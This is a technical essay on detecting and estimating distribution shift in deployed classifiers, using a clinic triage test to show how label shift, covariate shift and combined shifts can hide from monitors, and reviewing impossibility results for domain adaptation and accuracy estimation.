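A growing fault can look like an improvement in public health. If the fraction of ill people who look healthy rises from a quarter to a half while true prevalence stays at 0.533, the estimated prevalence drops from 0.4 to 0.267. The monitor would show the outbreak receding because the test is missing more cases.

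### Covariate shift that passes for label shift

This shift keeps p(y|x) from the source and changes the input frequencies to match some mixture of the source classes. In the triage example, weighting the frequencies of low, middle and high values by 0.8, 1 and 1.5 produces the covariate-shift world described earlier, with a prevalence of 0.256 and an accuracy of 80.4%.

If local doctors started using a rapid version of the clinic's test and referred more of the patients with high values, the clinic would see more high values, but patients with any given value would be as likely to be ill as before.

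The two normally distributed classes in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* carry this over to continuous inputs. Let φ₀ and φ₁ be the densities of classes 0 and 1, with variance 1 and different means. Class 0 makes up a share α of the source and the inputs are therefore

p(x) = α φ₀(x) + (1 − α) φ₁(x).

The target input distribution q(x) has the same form as p(x), with β in place of α. It is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift. Covariate shift is possible because p(x) is positive everywhere, so q(x)/p(x) is a valid weight for every input.

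Both assumptions allow the monitor to estimate the error of a classifier f by reweighting its mistakes on labeled source data, but the weights differ:

- under covariate shift, a mistake on input x has weight q(x)/p(x);
- under label shift, a mistake on class 0 has weight β/α and a mistake on class 1 has weight (1 − β)/(1 − α).

Subtracting the label-shift weight from the covariate-shift weight leaves (α − β)φ₁(x)/(α p(x)) for class 0 and −(α − β)φ₀(x)/((1 − α)p(x)) for class 1. Multiplying each by the density of its class in the source, and adding up over the mistakes, gives

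covariate-shift error − label-shift error = (α − β)(A₁ − A₀).

Here A₁ is the integral of φ₀(x)φ₁(x)/p(x) over the inputs that f assigns to class 1, and A₀ is the same integral over the inputs it assigns to class 0. The integrand is large where the classes overlap, so the two errors are equal only when f divides the overlap evenly. The second term in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign, so the paper omits this case and the order of the errors seems to depend only on whether α exceeds β.

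Suppose the means are 0 and 2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Under label shift, the share of class 1 then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the triage example. The classifier assigns inputs above a threshold to class 1.

| Threshold | Source error | Target error, covariate shift | Target error, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.30 | 12.6% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 1.69 | 11.2% | 13.8% | 17.9% |

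Covariate shift implies the larger error at a threshold of 1.00 and the smaller error at 1.69, although α and β are the same.

The last row matters most in practice, because a threshold of 1.69 gives the lowest error on the source data. Under label shift, the best threshold for the target is about 1.2, and moving to it lowers the error from 17.9% to 15.4%. But 1.69 is still the best threshold under covariate shift, where the same move raises the error from 13.8% to 16.4%. The unlabeled inputs are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the correction will lower the error or raise it by about as much.

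The true share of class 1 differs as well: it is about 0.30 under covariate shift, not 0.4.

### Label shift and covariate shift together

Real deployments may well combine an outbreak with a new referral rule. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, proposed an assumption that allows for both. Under factorizable joint shift, the target distribution is the source distribution times one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the class:

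q(x, y) = u(x) v(y) p(x, y).

Label shift is the special case in which u is constant, and covariate shift is the one in which v is constant. For example, He and colleagues imagine predicting people's health from their wealth using hospital data. Unhealthy people are overrepresented in hospitals, and in this example so are rich people. If the two biases multiply, the shift from the hospital to society at large is factorizable.

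Every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and also a covariate shift followed by a label shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) gives this interpretation and credits it to Dong, Jiang and Yang (2025).

In the triage example, suppose an outbreak raises prevalence from 0.2 to 0.6. This label shift, with v(ill) = 3 and v(healthy) = 0.5, changes the shares of patients with low, middle and high values to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. These patients are now ill with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Then the clinic starts sending some patients with high values straight to the hospital, and more people with low values walk in, which changes the shares to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. This covariate shift has u = (4/3, 1, 3/4). Prevalence among the clinic's patients is now 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.53, and accuracy is 71%. The monitor still estimates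 a prevalence of 0.4 and an accuracy of 78%.

The recipe works for any positive v. Given the target inputs, set

u(x) = q(x) / Σ v(y) p(x, y),

where the sum is over the classes. Summing u(x)v(y)p(x, y) over the classes then returns q(x). With two classes, only the ratio c = v(ill)/v(healthy) matters, and it multiplies the odds of illness at every input. Each row below fits the same inputs.

| Ratio c | Chance of illness for low, middle, high | Prevalence | Accuracy |
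|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.04, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.256 | 80.4% |
| 8/3 (label shift) | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.400 | 78.0% |
| 6 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.530 | 71.0% |
| 24 | 0.50, 0.86, 0.97 | 0.749 | 53.5% |

Tasche (2022) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that, with two classes, exactly one factorizable joint shift fits the target inputs for every prevalence strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the inputs carry some information about the class and no source input determines it with certainty. Unlabeled data therefore do not identify the shift. For three or more classes, Tasche derives the equations that the shift must satisfy but does not prove that a solution always exists or is unique.

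He et al. ran into this problem when they trained neural networks to learn u and v. With unlabeled target data, their training objective is at its minimum whenever the reweighted source inputs match the target inputs. They point out that setting v = 1 and u(x) = q(x)/p(x) achieves this, so the method can reduce to covariate shift. To prevent this, they allow u to take only a few values.

This works well in their experiment, which predicts health from wealth in simulated data and scores each method by negative log-likelihood (lower is better). Their method scored 0.626, compared with 0.600 for a model that used target labels, 0.765 for one that used only the source, and 0.771 to 0.773 for four methods based on other assumptions. But the restriction happened to be correct in this simulation, because the true u takes just two values, one for the rich and one for the poor. The same restriction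 would fail in the triage example. Requiring any two of the three values to share a weight u always gives c = 8/3, which is label shift, even if the true ratio is 6.

The target prevalence from another source, such as a national statistics office, would determine c, and Tasche suggests using such figures where they exist. This still assumes the shift is factorizable. At a prevalence of 0.533, the only factorizable shift that fits the inputs gives an accuracy of about 71%, but the world in which a quarter of the ill look healthy has the same prevalence and an accuracy of 67%.

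Factorizable joint shift does rule out some of the worst cases. Because c multiplies all the odds equally, an input that indicated a higher risk than another in the source still does so in the target. A classifier that ranked patients correctly would still do so and would need only a new threshold. The spoiled reagent makes all values uninformative, and the canceling changes above reverse the order of low and middle values, so neither is a factorizable shift.

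The assumption can also account for inputs that fail a consistency test. For example, the shares 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 fail the test, and the maximum-likelihood mixture for them has a prevalence of 0.383. Adding a covariate shift that makes middle values a third more common and the others a seventh less common reproduces the shares exactly without changing the prevalence. Tasche shows that a label shift and this kind of combined shift give the same probability of illness for each input, provided the class priors agree. So if the inputs fail the test, their distribution within the classes must have changed, but a monitor's probabilities may still be right after correction for label shift.

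In the same paper, Tasche moves from classes to numerical labels, where the inputs may not determine the label distribution even under label shift. In his example, the input takes only two values, which are too few to determine the distribution of a numerical label. The share of the first value rises from about 0.155 in the source to 0.4 in the target. Tasche ran an iterative estimation method from three different starting guesses for the label distribution. All three runs matched the target share to within about 0.0001 but produced clearly different label distributions.

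### What happens when prevalence moves

Each construction above matches the inputs at a single moment. The new class-conditional distributions might then stay fixed while prevalence keeps changing, in which case the monitor would detect the shift if the share of middle values moved away from 0.30. In the table below, the prevalence, sensitivity and accuracy columns describe the moment when the match is perfect.

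| Construction | True prevalence | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Middle share once prevalence is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling changes | 0.400 | 0.500 | 70.0% | 0.267 |
| Mixing the classes | 0.533 | 0.475 | 67.3% | 0.300 |
| Covariate shift | 0.256 | 0.703 | 80.4% | 0.270 |
| Both shifts, with c = 6 | 0.530 | 0.509 | 71.0% | 0.306 |

The changes cancel only at a prevalence of 0.4. Middle values now occur in 0.2 of ill patients and about 0.367 of healthy ones, so their overall share falls as prevalence rises. At a prevalence of 0.6 the share is 0.267, and a test at the 5% level needs about 1,450 patients to detect the change with a power of 0.8. If prevalence rises only from 0.40 to 0.45, the share falls to 0.292 and the test needs almost 24,000 patients. In a clinic where prevalence hardly changes, the shift could go undetected for years.

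The input distributions of the ill and the healthy are both still in the mixture set, and any mixture of two members is also a member, so the middle share stays at 0.30 whatever the prevalence. As true prevalence goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, the monitor's estimate goes from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.45. The estimate is too low, but it rises and falls in proportion to prevalence, as an accurate one would. More months of monitoring would not reveal the error, because the new inputs would fit the mixture set too.

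The same property of the mixture set implies that a shift invisible at two different prevalences is invisible at every prevalence between them. A shift is therefore invisible at all prevalences exactly when the new distribution of each class is a mixture of the source classes. Canceling changes can also meet this condition, if h is a multiple of the difference between the healthy and ill distributions. The spoiled reagent is an example, with h = (0.12, 0, −0.12).

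The result is different if prevalence moves because the covariate shift continues, with p(y|x) still fixed. Suppose referrals keep changing the balance of low and high values while the share of middle values stays at 0.30. The shift remains invisible, but the estimate exaggerates every change in prevalence. As the share of high values rises from 0.1 to 0.6, true prevalence rises from 0.144 to 0.424, while the monitor's estimate rises from 0 to 1. Estimates that extreme should raise suspicion long before any test of fit does.

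The laboratory that grades on a curve violates the assumption of fixed distributions. Its cut-offs move with prevalence, so the distributions within the classes change every month while the overall shares stay the same. Because the changes cancel, they remain hidden for as long as the laboratory grades this way, and the estimate stays at 0.4.

A disease registry would immediately expose the mixing of classes, because 0.533 is far from 0.4. It would not expose the canceling changes from the spoiled reagent while true prevalence stayed at 0.4, because its figure would match the estimate. The two would differ once true prevalence moved away from 0.4.

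## What tests on model outputs miss in addition

Even a monitor that records every input in full would miss the shifts constructed above. Many monitors record only a summary of each input, such as the model's predicted class or score, so they also miss every shift that leaves the distribution of that summary unchanged. Lipton and colleagues note that identical input distributions always give identical distributions of predictions, but that different input distributions can also give identical distributions of predictions.

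### Counting the equations

Under label shift, the triage classifier's flag rate is 0.1 + 0.5π, where π is the prevalence. Any target flag rate from 0.1 to 0.6 therefore passes a consistency test.

Suppose the target shares of low, middle and high values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The flag rate is 0.3, and the monitor again estimates a prevalence of 0.4. But the middle share is 0.6 instead of 0.3, so these inputs lie far outside the mixture set. A test of the middle share would detect this with a power of 0.8 from roughly 20 patients, while no number of patients would be enough for a test of the flag rate.

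The flag rate is one number, and the monitor already uses it to estimate prevalence. Garg and colleagues give the general system, which has one equation for each value the summary can take and one unknown weight, q(y)/p(y), for each class. If the summary takes m values and there are k classes with linearly independent summary distributions, k equations determine the weights and the other m − k can check the assumption. With three raw test values and two classes, one equation is left, the condition on the middle share.

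Black-box shift estimation uses the predicted class as its summary, so m = k and there are no extra equations to check. If the confusion matrix is invertible, a solution exists for any target frequencies of the predicted classes. The estimated priors always sum to one because each column of p(ŷ|y) does. The solution can therefore be invalid only if a prior, and hence its weight, is negative.

How often that can happen depends on the confusion matrix. The share of all possible prediction frequencies that pass, measured by volume, equals the absolute value of the determinant of p(ŷ|y). This share is 0.5 in the triage example. For a ten-class classifier that is right 90% of the time in every class and spreads its errors evenly, it is about 0.35, and at 99% accuracy it is about 0.90. If the classifier was perfect on the source data, every set of frequencies passes. Real shifts do not spread evenly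 over this volume, so the share is not the probability of missing a shift. A more accurate classifier gives better estimates under label shift but makes label shift harder to refute from its predicted classes.

A negative weight is also easy to lose or misread. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a model, since a negative weight would reward the model for its mistakes. This is sensible for training, but a monitor who keeps only the adjusted weights loses the only warning that predicted classes can give. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, names inaccurate estimates of the classifier's error rates as another cause of estimates below 0 or above 1.

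Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. With 7 positives instead of 12, the estimate would have been negative. That would have been weak evidence that the test worked differently in the survey, because the false positive rate was estimated from a single error among 32 people.

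### When a hidden shift does no harm

The inputs that made the flag rate misleading could also occur when the monitor's estimates are correct. Suppose prevalence is 0.4 and the analyzer now reports three quarters of low results as middle, for ill and healthy patients alike. The shares become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier treats low and middle values the same way, so it still flags 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. Its accuracy is 78%, which matches the monitor's estimate, and the prevalence estimate is also correct.

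Here, the distribution of the summary within each class stays the same, however the rest of the input changes. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018) call this condition weak prior shift in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, and it is all their prevalence estimator requires. A test on the raw inputs would flag a change that affects neither the estimate nor the accuracy.

The same shares and prevalence also fit a test that has stopped working, in which case accuracy is 54%. From the raw inputs, the monitor would see that something within the classes has changed, but not which of these two changes occurred.

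### What scores add

A second threshold would have exposed the shift. Tasche points out that under label shift every classifier whose output carries information about the class must give the same prevalence, so a significant disagreement suggests that the assumption is wrong. Vaz and colleagues extend the estimate from classifiers to any numerical function g of the input whose average differs between the classes:

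π = (target average − healthy average) / (ill average − healthy average).

The table applies this formula to three choices of g. The target shares in the column headings are for low, middle and high values.

| Function g | Healthy average | Ill average | Estimate for 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Estimate for 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags high values | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flags middle and high values | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
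| Chance of illness in the source | 0.144 | 0.424 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Each number in the last column is a possible prevalence, so none would look wrong alone, but their disagreement rules out label shift. In the column before it, the three numbers agree, and any other function g would give the same result. If q(x) is a mixture of the source classes with prevalence π, averaging g over both sides of the mixture equation always gives π. The numbers therefore agree exactly even when the reagent has spoiled.

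A maximum-likelihood fit to the shares 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 gives yet another answer, 0.85, and the calculation shows no sign of a problem. *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (Tasche, 2014) gives the condition for such an answer to exist. Let R be the ratio of an input's probability among the ill to its probability among the healthy. With two classes, the likelihood equation has a solution strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when R and 1/R both average more than 1 over the target inputs. Here they average about 2.42 and 1.25. As in the earlier example of a combined shift, the fit becomes exact if the class distributions may change while R stays fixed, and 60% of the inputs in each class then have middle values.

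Full score distributions supply many more equations than a few thresholds do. With two classes, a score sorted into ten bins gives eight more equations than unknowns, and a continuous score sets no fixed limit on the number of equations. Vaz and colleagues propose a consistency test for scores. Its statistic is the smallest distance between the target score distribution and any mixture of the source classes' score distributions, and they simulate data from the fitted mixture to obtain a p-value.

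They also simulate a case where this test fails. Source scores have a variance of 1 in each class, with a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. In the target, 60% of cases are positive, and only the mean score for negatives shifts. The test detects most such shifts with high power, but its power drops when the mean for negatives reaches 2. All target scores then look like those of source positives, so the best-fitting mixture puts the share of positives at 100% instead of 60%.

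A test on scores can also miss changes that a test on inputs would detect, because different inputs may have the same score. Suppose a model gives some sharp and some blurred X-rays a pneumonia probability of 0.2. If a new scanner replaces the sharp ones with blurred ones, the score distribution stays the same. Garg and colleagues prove that calibrated scores are enough to identify the priors under label shift, given a slightly stronger form of linear independence. Their result assumes that label shift holds, and checking that assumption takes information that isn't needed to estimate the priors.

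Even perfect knowledge of the target scores gives only their overall distribution, not the distribution within each class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* simulates pure label shift with ten classes and builds prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. Sets calibrated class by class on source scores reached 89.1% coverage in the worst-covered class. They reached it because the simulation kept each class's score distribution fixed, a condition that unlabeled scores from a real deployment could not confirm.

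### Conformal test martingales

Some monitors test for any change in the data, not just whether label shift holds. Conformal test martingales do this one case at a time by testing whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. A conformity score measures how typical each case is, and the rank of a new score among those so far gives a p-value. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The martingale is a running score that grows when bets against uniformity succeed, as in the betting tests described earlier.

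However, uniform p-values do not imply exchangeable data. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs large shifts that leave the p-values uniform. The input x and label y are jointly normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The conformity score is the density of y given x before the shift. When both means are 0, the mean of y given x is x/2, so the score depends only on the distance between y and x/2.

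Moving the means of x and y from (0, 0) to (20, 10) does not change the distribution of y − x/2. In a simulation with 10,000 cases before the shift and 10,000 after it, the old and new data formed two completely separate clusters. The p-values still stayed almost perfectly uniform, and the martingale did not grow. A much smaller move, to (2, 2), raises the mean of y − x/2 by 1, and in that case the martingale rose above 10²⁵⁵.

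This monitor has all the labels, but it misses the shift because its score does not depend on where x lies. A plot of x would make the change obvious. Hallberg Szabadváry mentions a score that reveals the shift, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the old center of the data.

This covariate shift changes the inputs but not the distribution of y given x, and the model's prediction intervals remain valid and just as narrow. Hallberg Szabadváry argues that the martingale therefore misses only changes that do not affect the predictive guarantees. This defense is fair here because the score includes the true label, but it does not extend to scores computed without labels.

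In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a logistic regression that classified MNIST digits with 92.6% accuracy, and used its highest class probability as the conformity score. The experiment then replaced each digit in the test stream with a letter picked at random from the five handwritten EMNIST letters whose scores were closest to the digit's. The martingale could not distinguish the letters from a stream of digits, even though every prediction on them was wrong because the model can only output digits.

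The test quickly detected an unselected stream of letters, so it failed only when the letters were deliberately chosen to match the digits on the model's highest predicted probability. The frequencies of the predicted digits may well have changed, since they were not matched, and comparing the images themselves would have shown that they were no longer digits. But someone who knows which score a monitor uses could choose inputs the same way to evade it.

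The October paper also describes all shifts hidden from a given score. If cases are independent and the score is a fixed function, a shift is hidden from every martingale based on that score exactly when the score's distribution stays the same. Weighting each case in any target distribution by the ratio of its score's frequency in the source to that score's frequency in the target produces a hidden distribution. The result is the hidden distribution closest to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

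In the triage example, the flag can serve as the score. The flag rate is 0.2 in the source and 0.3 in the target with shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. To match the source rate, unflagged target cases get a weight of 0.8/0.7 and flagged ones a weight of 0.2/0.3, which changes the shares to about 0.114, 0.686 and 0.200. A test on flags would then detect no change, although the middle share is more than double its source value.

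The same method splits the divergence between source and target into a part that tests on the score can detect and a part that they miss. For the original target shares, the total divergence is 0.516. The change in the flag rate accounts for 0.026 of this, and the change in the balance of low and middle values among unflagged patients accounts for the other 0.490. The flag therefore preserves about 5% of the divergence between the two input distributions.

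### Changing the summary or collecting labels

If the target distribution were known in advance, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, the probability of a case in the target divided by its probability in the source. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that the hidden part is zero with this score. But this holds only for the target used to build the score, and the next shift is rarely known in advance.

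Using several scores covers more possible changes, but *Conformal Blindness* notes that separate tests need stricter thresholds to keep false alarms under control, which makes subtle changes harder to detect. Testing the full inputs would avoid having to choose a score, but two-sample tests lose power quickly in high dimensions, which is partly why Lipton and colleagues used model outputs instead. A monitor may therefore reasonably start with a simple summary and add others for the changes that would do the most damage.

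None of this helps with an invisible shift. The triage-flag monitor can detect the doubled middle share by recording one more threshold, but only outcome labels or other outside evidence can reveal the spoiled reagent.

More elaborate uses of the model have the same limitation. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on labeled source cases. They treat unusually high accuracy on the source cases afterwards as a sign of harmful shift. With a test level of α and K calibration rounds, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1) when the new inputs follow the source distribution. The test uses no target labels, so the true alarm rate has the same upper bound if every label changes but the input distribution stays the same.

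## Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation and accuracy estimation

A user who cannot tell what kind of shift has occurred may still want to train a classifier that works on the target, or at least estimate the current one's accuracy. Domain adaptation means training a classifier for the target from labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs. Theorists in this field studied the problem of missing target labels early on, and their theorems show which assumptions a guarantee needs.

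### The learner, the distance and the joint error

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study classification with two classes, 0 and 1. Their learner is any function that takes m labeled source cases and n unlabeled target inputs and returns a classifier. They compare the classifier's target error with the lowest target error in a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of classifiers such as all thresholds on a line. A condition on source and target *suffices* for domain adaptation if some learner can get within any chosen ε of that lowest error, with any chosen probability below 1, using sample sizes that depend only on ε and the probability.

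The distance d between the source and target input distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to a set on which two members of H disagree. For thresholds on a line, these sets are intervals. Unlabeled data are enough to estimate d if H is not too rich.

The joint error λ compares the labels:

λ = min [source error(h) + target error(h)], with the minimum over all h in H.

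If λ is small, a single classifier in H does well on both source and target. Nobody can calculate λ without target labels.

Both quantities come from a bound that Ben-David published with other coauthors in 2006. Apart from sampling error, every classifier h in H satisfies

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + d/2 + λ.

To see why, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h errs on a target case, either h* errs too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the probability that they disagree on a target input. That probability changes by at most d/2 if we replace target inputs with source inputs. On a source input, they can disagree only if one of them errs, so they disagree with probability at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

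In the triage example, let H contain the classifiers that flag nobody, high values, middle and high values, or everybody. The largest change in any share or sum of neighboring shares between source and target is 0.10, so d/2 = 0.10. The deployed classifier, which flags high values, has a source error of 0.16.

| World | Joint error λ | Bound on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|
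| 1 (label shift) | 0.380 | 0.640 | 0.220 |
| 2 (covariate shift) | 0.356 | 0.616 | 0.196 |
| 3 (test has stopped working) | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.460 |

The monitor can calculate the first two terms, which add up to 0.26 in every world, but it cannot calculate λ, the only term that differs between the worlds.

### Odd and even points

Ben-David and colleagues ask whether assuming covariate shift could make a small d or a small λ unnecessary. One of their examples has twelve evenly spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 11. Source inputs fall on the odd points with equal probability and always have label 0. Target inputs fall on the even points and always have label 1. No point occurs in both distributions, so no input has conflicting labels and covariate shift formally holds. Each classifier in H assigns 1 to everything left of its threshold and 0 to the rest.

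Because the points alternate, no interval contains more than one extra point of either kind, so its source and target probabilities differ by at most 1/6, and d = 1/3. With N points of each kind, d is 2/N, which approaches zero as N grows. One threshold classifies the source perfectly and another classifies the target perfectly, but the joint error is 5/6, or 1 − 1/N in general. (The paper's constants differ slightly, which does not affect the argument.) A learner that chooses a threshold with no source errors gets at least five of the six target points wrong.

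The usual version of covariate shift also requires every target input to occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each missing point a very small source probability would satisfy this requirement. If the even points together had a source probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 source cases would include one of them at most 1% of the time, so the learner would almost always receive the same data as before.

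### Reweighting can help or harm

The standard remedy for covariate shift gives more weight to source cases that resemble target inputs. In another example, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.

Without reweighting, the best threshold is 0.7. It misclassifies only the source inputs above 0.9, which are 10% of the total. With reweighting, only the source inputs above 0.9 count. They all have label 1, so the best threshold is 1. The table compares the target errors of these thresholds for two possible sets of target labels.

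| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Target error without reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Target error with reweighting | 0% | 100% |
| Joint error λ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The learner has the same data in both columns, so it cannot check whether covariate shift holds. Reweighting assumes that it does, which is true only when the target labels are all 1.

Both columns show shifts that a test on unlabeled inputs can detect. No mixture of the source classes lies entirely above 0.9, so a consistency test would reject label shift after a few target inputs. The user would then know that the distribution of inputs within at least one class has changed, but would still not know whether to reweight.

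### Two theorems with one proof

Theorem 1 of the 2010 paper shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice for domain adaptation. For every ε > 0, there are a labeled source distribution and a target input distribution such that, for any learner and sample sizes, some labeling of the target satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε but gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Theorem 2 replaces λ ≤ ε with d ≤ ε, so covariate shift and a small distance d do not suffice either.

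The theorems place mild conditions on H. Theorem 1 requires that, within some part of the input space, the regions that classifiers in H label 1 include at least three sets nested inside one another, as with thresholds. Theorem 2 requires the VC dimension of H to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

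The proof starts with a source and a target with no inputs in common. The labeling g assigns 1 to every target input, and g′ assigns 0. Both leave the source labels unchanged, so covariate shift holds under either.

The learner never sees a target label, so its data have the same distribution under g and g′. Suppose that it returns the classifier h. Under g, h errs wherever it predicts 0, and under g′ it errs wherever it predicts 1. Hence

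error under g + error under g′ = q(h(x) = 0) + q(h(x) = 1) = 1.

For every dataset, then, at least one of the two errors is at least 1/2. The probability of an error of at least 1/2 under g and the corresponding probability under g′ therefore add up to at least 1, so under at least one of these labelings, the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The argument also covers randomized learners if we treat their random bits as part of the data.

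No proof could strengthen these theorems to give an error above 1/2, because a learner can always ignore its data and guess each label at random.

We still have to keep d or λ small. For Theorem 2, the odd and even points do this when N is large. For Theorem 1, we can put alternating source and target points between 0.9 and 1 in the reweighting example and label the source points 1. The joint error is then about 0.2 under g and 0.1 under g′, and narrower intervals make both as small as we like.

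In the construction for Theorem 2, λ is close to 1 under g but exactly 0 under g′, where every source and target label is 0. The same data could therefore come from a trivial problem or from one where the source labels are useless.

The proof also limits accuracy estimation. If h has error e under g, it has error 1 − e under g′. An estimator returns the same number in both cases, so it must be off by at least |e − 1/2| in one of them. If h agrees with g on every target input, this is 50 percentage points. Swapping the classes in the triage example likewise gave accuracies of 78% and 22% for the same inputs.

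When d and λ are both small, the 2006 bound guarantees that any classifier with a small source error also has a small target error. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption is in a sense irrelevant, because it cannot replace either condition and adds nothing when both hold.

### How much data covariate shift needs

If every target input also occurs in the source, covariate shift identifies q(y|x) given unlimited source data. But users have limited data, and Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total sample size needed under covariate shift can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is true even under strong assumptions about how source and target are related, and even if some classifier in a small known class makes no errors on the target.

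They also show, more encouragingly, that in some settings most of this large sample can be unlabeled target inputs, with no more labeled source cases than a problem without shift usually needs. Unlabeled target data can therefore help with training, once the user has assumed covariate shift.

Such data are of little use for checking the assumption itself. The 2010 paper cites the observation that the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples when there are far more possible inputs than cases. If the samples share no input, any labels are compatible with covariate shift. This would be true for X-rays even if the user had every target label, because no two images are identical. To find evidence against covariate shift, the user would have to group similar images and assume that those in each group have similar label probabilities.

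### Aligning the features can hide the shift

The bound inspired a popular family of methods that train a neural network to classify the source well while giving its internal features the same distribution in source and target. This reduces the source error and d, but nothing in the training keeps λ small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that the target error can therefore be high even when the source error and d are both small.

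In their example, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that assigns 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors, so λ = 0. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But source features now have label 1 above 1/2, while target features have label 1 below 1/2. Any classifier of these features is wrong about each value in either the source or the target, so its two errors sum to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

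The alignment also hides a shift that any reasonable test would detect in the raw inputs, since the source and target inputs do not overlap. The aligned target features match the source features exactly, so they pass a consistency test with an estimated prevalence of 1/2, which happens to be correct. But the classes have swapped places, as in the most extreme case of mixing the classes, so a classifier that is perfect on the source would have an estimated target accuracy of 100% and a true target accuracy of zero.

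Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for when prevalence differs between source and target. If the features align perfectly, the source and target errors sum to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. If prevalence goes from 0.2 to 0.4, this bound is only 1.7%. A simple count gives a much stronger bound. With aligned features, a classifier predicts class 1 equally often in source and target, so its predicted frequencies must differ from the true ones by at least 0.2 in total, and its errors must sum to at least 20%. Both bounds are zero in their first example, where prevalence is 1/2 in both source and target.

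They then trained such a network on pairs of digit collections with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although ordinary overfitting to the source could also have contributed.

### Accuracy is as hard to identify as the labels

Most monitors are only meant to estimate a classifier's accuracy. Proposition 1 of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows that this is in general no easier than training a new classifier. If the classifier can be any function of the input, its target accuracy is identifiable from p(x, y) and q(x) exactly when q(y|x) is.

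One direction is immediate, since anyone who knows q(x) and q(y|x) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that the assumptions allow two rules, r and r′, that differ on inputs of positive probability. With two classes, choose a classifier f that predicts 0 wherever r(1|x) is larger than r′(1|x) and 1 wherever it is smaller. On each of these inputs f is more likely to be wrong under r, and

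error under r − error under r′ = Σ q(x) |r(1|x) − r′(1|x)| > 0.

The inputs are the same under both rules, so they cannot determine the accuracy of f.

This proof chooses a classifier to suit the two rules, but a monitor has one fixed classifier, whose accuracy may be identifiable even when q(y|x) is not. Suppose the user of the triage test knows that its flag rates among the ill and among the healthy have not changed (weak prior shift). Accuracy is then 78%, as in the earlier example of a harmless shift, even though the chances of illness among unflagged patients are not identifiable. For low and middle values, they could be 0.10 and 0.40, or 0.19 and 0.28, among other pairs.

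The accuracy of a different classifier would still be uncertain, as the proposition requires. A classifier that flags middle and high values is 72% accurate if the chances are 0.10 and 0.40, and about 65% accurate if they are 0.19 and 0.28. A user with such knowledge can monitor the current classifier without labels but may not be able to choose a better threshold.

### Prediction sets have to grow

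A user might respond to this uncertainty with prediction sets (lists of candidate labels). Listing every class for every input always covers the true class without target labels, but such sets are useless. Proposition 2 of *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives a lower bound on how much usefulness prediction sets must lose to cover every class without these labels.

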